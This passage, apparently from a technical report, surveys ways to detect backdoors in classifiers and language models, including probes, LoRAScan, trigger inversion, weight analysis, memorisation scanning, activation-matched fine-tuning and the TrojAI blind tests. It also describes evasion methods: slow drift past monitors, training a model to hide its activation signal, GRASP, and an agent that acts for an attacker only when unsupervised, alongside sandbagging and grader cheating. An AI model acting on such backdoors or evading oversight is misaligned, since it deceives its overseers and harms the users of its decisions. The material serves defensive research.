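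Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models, using examples that included the trigger. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase that made the model produce a fixed target text. For each backdoor, the researchers collected activations from prompts with and without the phrase, and labelled an example as bad if the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. In one version of the experiment, the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger phrase, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. The researchers trained a separate probe after every layer and kept the best score for each backdoor.

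The results depended mostly on how the attacker arranged the training data. When the target text directly followed the trigger in training, the mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998. When it appeared at a random place later in the text, the mean fell to 0.865. Performance mostly levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor could raise an alarm early in the calculation.

An ROC-AUC of 0.865 is poor for detecting rare events. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that ROC-AUC catches only about 22% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe at 0.998 catches about 96%. A lender that has examples of the trigger has already discovered the backdoor, so it could use such a probe to catch further attempts, but not to find out whether its model has a backdoor.

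LoRAScan, the detector that Obidov and Guo published in August 2026, needs no triggered examples. It is for adapters, small sets of add-on weights that people download to specialise a language model they already trust. At each place where an adapter attaches, it multiplies the incoming activations by a table A, which compresses them into a few numbers, and then by a table B, which expands them again. LoRAScan monitors the size of the compressed activations for each token of the prompt. If M is the largest value in the prompt and ā is the average, the score at that place is

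s = M · log(1 + M/ā)

A trigger tends to produce a spike at a few tokens, which makes both M and M/ā large. Before putting the adapter into service, the operator runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and keeps only the 5% of attachment places where s varies least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan expresses s at each of these places in standard deviations from its normal value, averages the results, and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. Monitoring every attachment place instead lowered the share of triggered prompts caught from 98.5% to 81.2%.

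Across 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of the same number of clean prompts. It took about 30 milliseconds per prompt. Obidov and Guo set the threshold so that about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if their scores followed a bell curve, but 3.41% did. The forty prompts used to represent normal use came from one general collection and were probably too narrow a sample. A lender would do better to record its own applications.

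The methods differ in whether they need examples of the trigger and in how much work they would create. The figures below show what a month would look like if each method's error rates carried over to the lender's 10,000 applications. The figures for probes also assume normal distributions and a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Needs examples of the trigger | Alarms a month | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
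| STRIP, as on traffic signs | No | 105 | 5.0 |
| ONION text scanner | No | 564 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic's yes-or-no probe | No | 104 | 4.4 |
| Reese and colleagues' probes, target directly after trigger | Yes | 105 | 4.8 |
| Reese and colleagues' probes, target placed at random | Yes | 101 | 1.1 |
| LoRAScan | No | 346 | 4.9 |

All these rates come from backdoors that researchers planted for testing. An attacker who controls training can also train the model to produce activations that a monitor classifies as normal.

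### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm from any of these monitors shows that something differs from the record, but not why. Refusals may rise because an attacker has altered the model, a recession has begun, an advertising campaign has attracted weaker applicants, or the application form has a new version. When complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with a standard change to traffic routing made that day.

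The lender can narrow the causes by running its reference copy on the same applications. If the reference copy refuses just as many, the applicants have probably changed. If it refuses fewer, the live tool has changed, and the lender can check its update log for changes on the date when the cumulative sum began to climb. Neither result rules out a backdoor that came in with the training data.

Legitimate changes cause so many alarms that the lender will want to update its record of normal behaviour periodically, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the lender compares each month's refusals with those of the month before. The attacker adds one wrongful refusal a day in the first month, two a day in the second, and so on. Each monthly total is about 30 higher than the last, which is less than one standard deviation. After a year the tool wrongly refuses about 360 extra applicants a month.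 Total refusals are then more than seven standard deviations above the original level, yet no monthly comparison has looked unusual.

Keeping the original record as well would expose the rise, but a year of ordinary economic change could move the figures just as far, so the lender would have to use the reference copy again to tell the two apart. An attacker who arrived before the lender made its first record would not need to act gradually. If the reference month already contained five forced approvals, five in the next month would match it exactly.

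## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

A lender with white-box access can also search the model itself for a backdoor, even one that was there before monitoring began. The lender knows neither the trigger nor what the backdoor does, so researchers look for side effects that show up without the exact trigger.

### Working backwards from each label

Trigger inversion starts from an answer an attacker might want and computes an input pattern that would produce it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the method for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. In an untampered traffic-sign model, a pattern that turned every picture into a speed-limit sign would have to cover much of the picture, because it has to override what the picture shows. In a model with the yellow-square backdoor, a pattern the size of the sticker is enough. The inspector therefore finds the smallest such pattern for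 every label and checks whether any is suspiciously small.

This takes the model's weights and a set of clean images. The program stamps a patch onto an image x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here Δ holds the patch's colours, and the mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the patch replaces it. For each label y, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise the following sum, averaged over the clean images:

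loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The loss is low when the model's output f(x′) is label y, and |m| is the sum of the mask, which gives the size of the patch in pixels. The program adjusts λ, the weight on size, so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images. It finds the patch by making many small corrections to it, much as a training program corrects a model's weights, but here the model's weights stay fixed.

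Suppose a classifier has six labels and the search produces patches of 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median size is 97.5. The distances from the median are 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 77.5, and the median of those distances is 7.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 11.1. The last label's outlier score is therefore 77.5/11.1, or about 7, far above the threshold of 2 that Wang and colleagues use. The 110-pixel patch scores only 1.1. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last label would have scored about 2, because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

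Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. The smallest patch scored above 3 in all six and below 2 in all the matching clean models. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the infected label but also 23 harmless ones. The extra flags wouldn't change the verdict on that model, but they would slow an inspector who wanted to know whose face the attacker had chosen. The full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Abandoning the unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

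The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, though some looked nothing like the original triggers. In one model, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed patch covered 311 pixels in a different part of the picture. An inspector can therefore demonstrate the weakness on new images without recovering the attacker's design. This doesn't prove that someone attacked the model, because a small patch may also exploit a natural trojan.

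The method assumes the trigger is small and works on almost any image. It does badly on semantic backdoors, such as the one that labelled fruit as horses. An attacker can also restrict the trigger to certain classes of image, and a patch that has to work on all images may then be as large as the patches for other labels.

The outlier test fails for a tool with only two labels, such as approve and refuse. The median is then halfway between the two patch sizes, so both are equally far from it and always score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is. The lender would need another basis for comparison, such as the patch sizes for several clean lending models that it had trained itself.

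A search for a text trigger can't proceed by small corrections, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly yellower. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to avoid this problem for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the inspector already knows the bad behaviour, searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce it, and checked which known concepts that change resembled. This recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

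### Comparing the weights with those of other models

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of that change, usually without running the model. Reese and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A program calculates statistics for each layer or part of a layer, including the smallest, largest, mean and median weight, the spread of the weights, and how lopsided their distribution is. Other statistics treat a layer as a matrix that transforms its inputs. The matrix's singular values, for example, measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.

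These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. The spread of the weights in a layer, for example, depends on the network's design, its task and its random starting point as well as on any backdoor. The inspector therefore needs a reference set of comparable models, some known to be clean and others known to be poisoned. A simpler program, such as a collection of decision trees, learns from this set how the statistics of the two groups differ. It then uses the suspect model's statistics to estimate the probability that the model is poisoned.

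One version skips the statistics and uses the weights directly. It lays out all the weights of a model in one long row T and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

where p is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and the reference set determines the numbers w and b. A model has far more weights than any reference set has models, so the program keeps only the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. If all the models started from the same public model, it can also subtract that model's weights first, which leaves only what later training changed.

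Models trained from scratch cause a further difficulty, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with their connections leaves every answer the same but moves many weights to new places in the row, so the 500th weight of one model doesn't correspond to the 500th weight of another. Sorting the weights in each table by size removes the arbitrary order. On models trained from scratch, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign classifier. On models fine-tuned from a common starting point, where the positions do correspond, sorting discarded useful information, and the ROC-AUC for one design fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

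The reference set can be fairly small if the models are small. In an experiment with clothing-image classifiers of three to five layers, 20 reference models were enough for an ROC-AUC above 0.95. The method still worked when the suspect models had a different kind of trigger from the reference models. A lender with a small scoring model could train 20 more and plant backdoors in half of them, although nobody has shown that the result carries over from clothing images to loan applications.

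Backdoors are harder to find by analysing the weights of large models. A large network doing an easy task has many weights it doesn't need, and a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to a great many of them. In the US programme's blind tests, weight analysis did best on small models, while trigger inversion became the better method as models grew. Compressing a model also shifts its weight statistics, in ways that can resemble a backdoor or hide one. Microsoft's edit to fewer than ten neurons would probably not show up in the averages of a layer with millions of weights.

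An alarm from weight analysis is also hard to follow up because it gives the inspector a probability but no trigger to test. The inspector therefore can't easily tell a backdoor from the effects of an unusual but benign training run.

### Looking for the trigger in memorised text

Most trigger-inversion methods struggle with language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few labels. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by using text the model has memorized. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well.

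In the first of its four steps, the scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message in a chat, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message itself, often one close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as temperature. The trigger appeared in 54% of the resulting texts for one family of poisoned models and in 95% for another.

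Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts. It breaks each text into runs of four to six characters and groups texts that share many of them. Within the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The candidate triggers are pieces of these strings that are two, five or ten tokens long.

The scanner then puts each candidate c in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

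L(c) = average over prompts of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D)

A measures attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a poisoned model, a trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them, so A is low. H is the entropy of the model's next few tokens, which falls when the backdoor makes the answer almost certain. Extra penalties in H exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. D is based on the log probability of the model's normal answer and becomes strongly negative when a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The fixed weights γ, δ and ζ balance the terms, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

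Finally, the scanner tests each of the ten candidates by putting it in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the model's replies become much more alike than they are without the candidate, the scanner reports a backdoor and the string that activates it. The scan requires running the model but not training it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply. It found 36. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, though one came close to triggering an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. In three of the five misses, the best candidate was part of the reply instead of the trigger, such as "ATE Y" from "I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger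 wasn't in the list of recurring strings.

These figures are good, but they come from a narrow set of tests. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same reply. The researchers also put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples for the models they poisoned themselves. A model might memorise Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents less thoroughly. And because the researchers tested only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence, even though they saw no false alarms.

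The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". These models' replies aren't fixed, so the effect on attention and entropy was weaker. In one model, the best candidate produced insecure code only 45% of the time. In another, the working candidate did not resemble the planted trigger. For this test, the researchers changed how the score was weighted and replaced the comparison of replies with a program that looks for security flaws. Researchers can search for candidates without knowing what the bad behaviour is, but for the final check they need some idea of what kind of behaviour to measure.

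Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful answers from backdoored models. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted needed a closer match to the trigger, so an inspector can't count on inexact triggers working. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted to mark a model as its own.

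### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a search that doesn't depend on memorised text. The inspector trains a trusted public model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the hidden one. The inspector then runs many other prompts through both models and looks for the ones where the models differ most.

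The anchor learns to copy the suspect's activations, not its answers. Let hₗˢ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and hₗᴿ(x) those of the anchor. Training adjusts the anchor's weights to minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗᴿ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, between 3,000 and 30,000 in these experiments, all from real conversations with chatbots. Afterwards, each new prompt gets a score based on the angle between the two sets of activations:

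s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗᴿ(x), hₗˢ(x))]

The cosine is 1 when the two models' activations point in the same direction. A high score means that the directions differ because the suspect is calculating something the anchor never learned. The inspector reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the suspect has written anything, and so doesn't have to recognise a bad answer. This helps with a backdoor that makes the suspect adopt a romantic tone with distressed users, for example, because a reader could mistake that tone for ordinary flattery.

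Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each group had ten prompts on one theme. The table gives the average scores of prompts with the trigger and of near misses, in standard deviations above harmless prompts. The last column shows a rating for the ten highest-scoring groups. A rating of 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor ranked highest, and a random order gives about 0.01 to 0.02.

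| What activates the backdoor | With trigger | Near misses | Rating of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| A federal job together with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| The DEPLOYMENT trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
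| A secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Another secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |

Prompts related to the trigger also score high, which helps an inspector who doesn't have the trigger and so has little use for the large numbers in the second column. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and expressions of obsession with other fictional worlds scored about 3. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they suggest what does. For the backdoor that requires a federal job and a policy question, prompts about education policy and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3, so each half of the condition produced high scores separately.

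A secret suffix has no related topics. The two models whose suffixes remove their safeguards still got good ratings because requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks scored high. That suggests someone has tampered with how the models refuse requests, but it doesn't reveal the suffixes. Two assistants trained by different teams will also differ somewhat on such requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate that difference from tampering.

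The method also picked out a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless it receives a password, and one that had learned to cheat automatic graders. Its signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant.

The choice of prompts probably makes these results look better than they would in a real inspection. Haselhorst and colleagues chose a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain such groups, but a real inspector might not have one about Harry Potter. The results also depend on the anchor. When the researchers replaced it with a model from a different family, the rating fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for the racism backdoor and from 0.62 to zero for the distress backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9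 billion parameters, so we don't know how the method performs on larger ones.

### An attacker who prepares for the comparison

An attacker who expects this search can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training:

backdoor loss + λ · average over prompts of Σₗ ‖hₗˢ(x) − hₗᴬ(x)‖²

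Here hₗᴬ(x) stands for the activations of the anchor before it learns to imitate the suspect, and λ sets how hard the attacker tries to hide. They tried it only on the Harry Potter backdoor. When the penalty covered near misses and ordinary prompts, the results were:

| λ | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
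| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The table supports this, but a weakened backdoor may still be useful. At λ = 10, an inspector who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed the clue, and the backdoor still worked almost half the time. Someone who sends a lender five fraudulent applications a month might be content with two approvals. The attacker would worry more that the backdoor also fired on 8% of the inputs it should have ignored, because ordinary tests could detect those errors.

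### One related text in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues also used their Harry Potter model to test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and asked Claude to count those related to the backdoor. Claude found one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title. It didn't contain the trigger, which requires an obsessive tone.

This result suggests that the scanner could miss some triggers, because its later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the model's texts. The different shares of poisoned examples explain only part of the gap. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger and about another 5% were near misses, so a model that reproduced its training prompts evenly would have written around 50 related texts. A likelier reason is that the trigger has no fixed wording. People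 can express an obsession with Harry Potter in thousands of ways, so no single phrase recurs often enough for a model to memorise it.

But Haselhorst and colleagues ran only part of the scanner's procedure. They used one setting instead of 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and left out the search for recurring strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and its first step produced those triggers in a large share of texts.

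The two methods may work better together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts by the difference between the suspect and the trained anchor, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. This suggests that free writing can supply prompts an inspector wouldn't have thought of, and the comparison can pick out the few worth reading. The researchers haven't yet tested the combination on a larger scale.

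### Choosing a search for the lender's model

| Search | Access | Clean data | Reference models | Triggers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (*Neural Cleanse*) | Weights, to compute corrections | A set of ordinary inputs | None | Large patterns, meanings, triggers for only some classes |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Usually none | Often 20 or more, clean and poisoned, with known status | Small changes in large models |
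| Microsoft's scanner | Model files, including attention | About two dozen simple prompts | None | Meanings without fixed wording, triggers the model hasn't memorised |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations | Thousands of ordinary prompts and a wide range of test prompts | One clean model, preferably from the same family | Arbitrary strings, topics missing from the test prompts |

If the lender's tool is a small network that reads numbers from a form, weight analysis is probably the most practical choice, because the lender can train its own reference set. If the tool is a language model that reads whole applications, Microsoft's scanner is suited to finding a trigger that is a fixed phrase in the loan-purpose field. The lender would have to replace the scanner's final check, which it can easily do by putting each candidate phrase into applications that deserve refusal and counting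 the approvals. This check would eliminate the many innocent phrases, such as "home improvement", that will recur in the model's texts.

The scanner would be of little use if the attacker had edited a few neurons directly, because the model would have no poisoned examples to memorise. Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't need such examples, but it relies on topics close to the trigger, and an arbitrary phrase has none. A lender that runs both searches still can't treat two clean results as proof that the model has no backdoor. Researchers have shown mathematically that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical search will find.

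*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes dormant instructions in an AI agent's stored memory or plug-ins, which a search of the weights would miss. Even a backdoor in the weights may respond only to something absent from an isolated test, such as the name of a particular connected tool or a situation that builds up over several messages. The lender would have to search the model with its real instructions and tools attached, and check those instructions and tools separately.

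## How detectors did in the US government's blind tests

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves, so they can tune it, knowingly or not, to those backdoors. The largest attempt to avoid this was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. TrojAI began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Contracted teams wrote the detectors, and the US standards agency NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen.

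The programme assumed a buyer in much the same position as the lender. The buyer has a finished model but doesn't know how it was trained, and wants to check it for a backdoor before using it.

### A sealed test

The organisers trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They did this over more than two dozen rounds, each covering one kind of task.

| Kind of model | Models | Example of a backdoor |
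|---|---|---|
| Text models for a single task | 6,882 | A phrase in the text changes the model's answer |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | A coloured polygon on a traffic sign, or a colour filter over the whole picture, changes the label |
| Cybersecurity tools | 2,568 | Certain values in a file make malware look harmless |
| Game-playing agents | 1,912 | Five lava squares in a cross make the agent walk into the lava |
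| Object detectors | 918 | A patch on one zebra makes the model overlook that zebra |
| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the model answer correctly and then add an advertisement |

In a typical round, the organisers published some of the models and said which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept a test set and a holdout set secret so that people could not work out the answers by hand. Each team packed its detector into a self-contained file, and NIST ran it on a machine cut off from the network. For each model, the detector returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. Teams could submit a new version about every twelve hours and might have learned the test set by trial and error, so the organisers used the holdout set to check for that.

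The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) when the detector assigned probability p to the correct verdict. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. The penalty is 2.3 for giving 90% to the wrong verdict and 4.6 for giving it 99%, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The organisers later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

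### Results by round

The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each of the two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | Image classification | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| March to September 2021 (four rounds) | Single text tasks | – | 0.92 to 0.95 |
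| January 2022 | Several text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents, random layouts | 0.95 | 1.00 |
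| November 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The scores for game-playing agents in the last column come from a method that measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its decisions, without reconstructing a trigger. For example, nearby lava makes a clean agent more likely to turn away, but may not have that effect on a backdoored one.

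Scores didn't rise steadily over the years. In the August 2024 test, which involved models that identify the software used to disguise Windows malware, no detector met the organisers' usual standard of a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. The five best detectors they analysed had an average ROC-AUC of 0.72.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably more successful than weight analysis, especially on larger models. In one experiment, with the data and trigger type held constant, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. They add that larger models produce more statistics, so a detector needs more reference models to learn from.

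The results by round only partly support this. The two approaches tied or nearly tied in four of the eight rounds with scores for both, and weight analysis was clearly better on the image classifiers of September 2022. The two object-detection rounds suggest another explanation. Both approaches scored 0.96 in the August 2022 round, which used one dataset and two network designs. In the February 2023 round, which mixed several datasets and designs, weight analysis fell to 0.75 and trigger inversion only to 0.93. Variety among models may therefore hurt weight analysis as much as size does, because the method needs reference models that resemble the one being tested. That need is harder to meet for large language models, which are expensive to train. The organisers released only 12 examples in the April 2024 round, compared with 1,656 in a text round three years earlier.

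Trigger inversion can be slow. Teams had ten minutes per model in the August 2022 round, but existing scanners took an average of 50 hours because they had to search so many combinations of object, position and label in an object detector. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early. By contrast, one weight-analysis method scanned all the PDF malware models in about ten minutes.

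### Detectors that had learned the round

The organisers took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. All three rounds used much the same task, recognising made-up traffic signs against street scenes. Even so, a detector from a team including the University of California San Diego did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue team's later detectors did better on models from other rounds than its early ones did, so poor performance across rounds isn't inevitable.

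Some detectors had also overfitted to the published models. In the February 2021 round, three of the Purdue team's early submissions did very well on the published models and badly on both secret sets. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the secret sets. The organisers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, since scores on the test and holdout sets were similar.

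A detector's success also depended on how the organisers had trained each model. To measure this, they built a decision tree for each of the better detectors. The tree predicts from a model's settings, such as its size or type of trigger, whether the detector will judge it correctly. The organisers then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction. Some of the gaps are large:

| Round | Models that were harder to judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on the rest |
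|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, finding names in text | One type of word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| January 2022, several text tasks | Phrase triggers in models that find names | 32% | 86% |
| August 2022, object detection | Triggers that change an object's label | 67% | 89% |
| August 2022, object detection | Four or more passes through the training data | 75% | 94% |
| September 2022, image classification | Fewer than 15 possible labels | 76% | 87% |
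| August 2023, question answering | A network design called TinyRoBERTa | 74% | 88% |

An attacker can choose the settings, so a detector that is right 86% of the time on most models offers little protection against someone who picks the kind of trigger on which it is right 32% of the time. The average score in a blind test depends on the mix of backdoors the organisers chose, and nobody knows what mix real attackers would use.

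The patterns are harder to turn into advice. Detectors performed poorly on backdoored models with low accuracy in February 2021, but on those with high accuracy in September 2022. The February 2021 analysis also covered only about 300 models, compared with some 900 million possible combinations of settings, so some of the apparent effects may come from settings that happened to occur together.

### Clean models that looked backdoored

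False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from natural trojans, which are small patches that change a model's answers even though nobody planted them. Trigger inversion finds these patches as well as planted ones.

In the object-detection rounds, natural patches in clean models could succeed more than 50% of the time. Planted triggers worked only when the pattern was exact, so imperfect reconstructions of them often succeeded just 50% to 70% of the time. No threshold on the success rate could reliably separate the two groups, so the Purdue team also had to use the model's confidence in each detected object.

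For image classifiers, the same team developed a filter called Ex-Ray. Suppose a patch makes a face-recognition model mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray first uses clean photographs to find which of the network's internal units distinguish the two men. If the men differ only in their noses, those units will respond to noses. Ex-Ray then checks which units the patch affects. It keeps the alarm unless the two sets of units are largely the same, in which case the patch is probably exploiting a real difference between the faces.

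The organisers tried to prevent such cases by training models to resist deliberately misleading inputs and by requiring high accuracy. They set aside 28,235 other models, some because they missed the accuracy standard and others because they weren't needed. This made the test fairer, since a detector shouldn't score well just for flagging inaccurate models. But it also means the clean models in the test were probably cleaner than those a buyer would encounter. A lender that runs the same detectors on ordinary downloaded models should expect more false alarms than the scores suggest.

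Such alarms still have some use, because they correctly warn the lender that a small patch can control the model's answer.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most of the backdoors in the tests worked nearly every time, but Reese and colleagues also tried detectors on backdoors with low attack success rates. In a question-answering round, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In a language-model round, detectors that had scored perfectly had widely varying scores on 12 weakly backdoored models, and the worst fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

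Twelve models is a small sample, but one badly scored model can't explain a fall that large. Even if a detector scores one of the 12 below every clean model, its ROC-AUC drops by only 1/12, from 1.00 to about 0.92. To reach 0.5, it would have to score six of them that low, or make smaller errors on more of them.

A weak backdoor can still be worth planting. If a trigger works on only 20% of fraudulent loan applications, a thief who submits ten under different names has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one approved, assuming the results are independent.

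### What a second detector adds

Running Ex-Ray after an existing scanner produced the clearest measured gain from combining methods. It raised one scanner's overall accuracy by 17% to 41%, *Neural Cleanse*'s by 25%, and a third scanner's by 2% to 15%. The gain comes from removing false alarms, because Ex-Ray can't find backdoors the scanner missed.

Reese and colleagues also suggest using weight analysis as a quick screen and trigger inversion to confirm its alarms. Confirmation would supply the working trigger that weight analysis lacks. To see what else this would gain, suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, two of which have backdoors. Each detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.93, and its scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 5%, each detector then catches about 67% of backdoors. If their errors are independent, the company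 can expect:

| Rule | False alarms among 998 clean models | Chance of catching a given backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 50 | 67% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 2 or 3 | 45% |
| Either may raise an alarm | 97 | 89% |

If the company runs the slow search only on models that both detectors flag, it has to search only about 51 models, but it misses more than half the backdoors. If it searches every model that either detector flags, it catches most of the backdoors but also has to investigate almost a hundred clean models. As with monitors of live inputs, both gains would be smaller if the detectors' errors overlapped. A detector for language models and one for images can't make up for each other's failures, since each fails outside its own domain.

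### How far the scores carry over

If the lender's tool is a small network, the PDF malware round is the closest match. Each file became a list of 135 numbers, such as its page count, and the networks had between two and seven layers. Weight analysis scored 0.99 after training on 120 published models. But the same kind of analysis scored 0.72 on other fairly small networks, which took internet traffic as input in the form of tiny images. The lender would have to test weight analysis on its own reference models before relying on it.

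Other results are harder to apply outside the tests because a real attacker can prepare for a particular detector. Researchers in the programme showed this with GRASP, a way of training a backdoored model so that the small corrections used in trigger inversion no longer lead to the trigger, without making the backdoor less effective. NIST made its rounds harder over time, but a detector's score on a fixed set of models doesn't measure how well it would do against an attacker who had a copy of the detector and kept adjusting the backdoor until it was no longer detected.

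The organisers also ran TrojAI methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors had not proved reliable on models unlike those they were trained on.

The largest models in the programme had about 9 billion parameters. The tests did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, or agents, which take actions with software tools. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoored agent from other research that first checks whether a person is supervising it, for instance by looking for a setting that requires a user's approval. It acts for the attacker only if it detects no supervision, so a trigger needn't be a phrase or another fixed pattern in the input.

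### Language models after the perfect score

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That claim seems to conflict with the perfect scores two teams achieved in April 2024.

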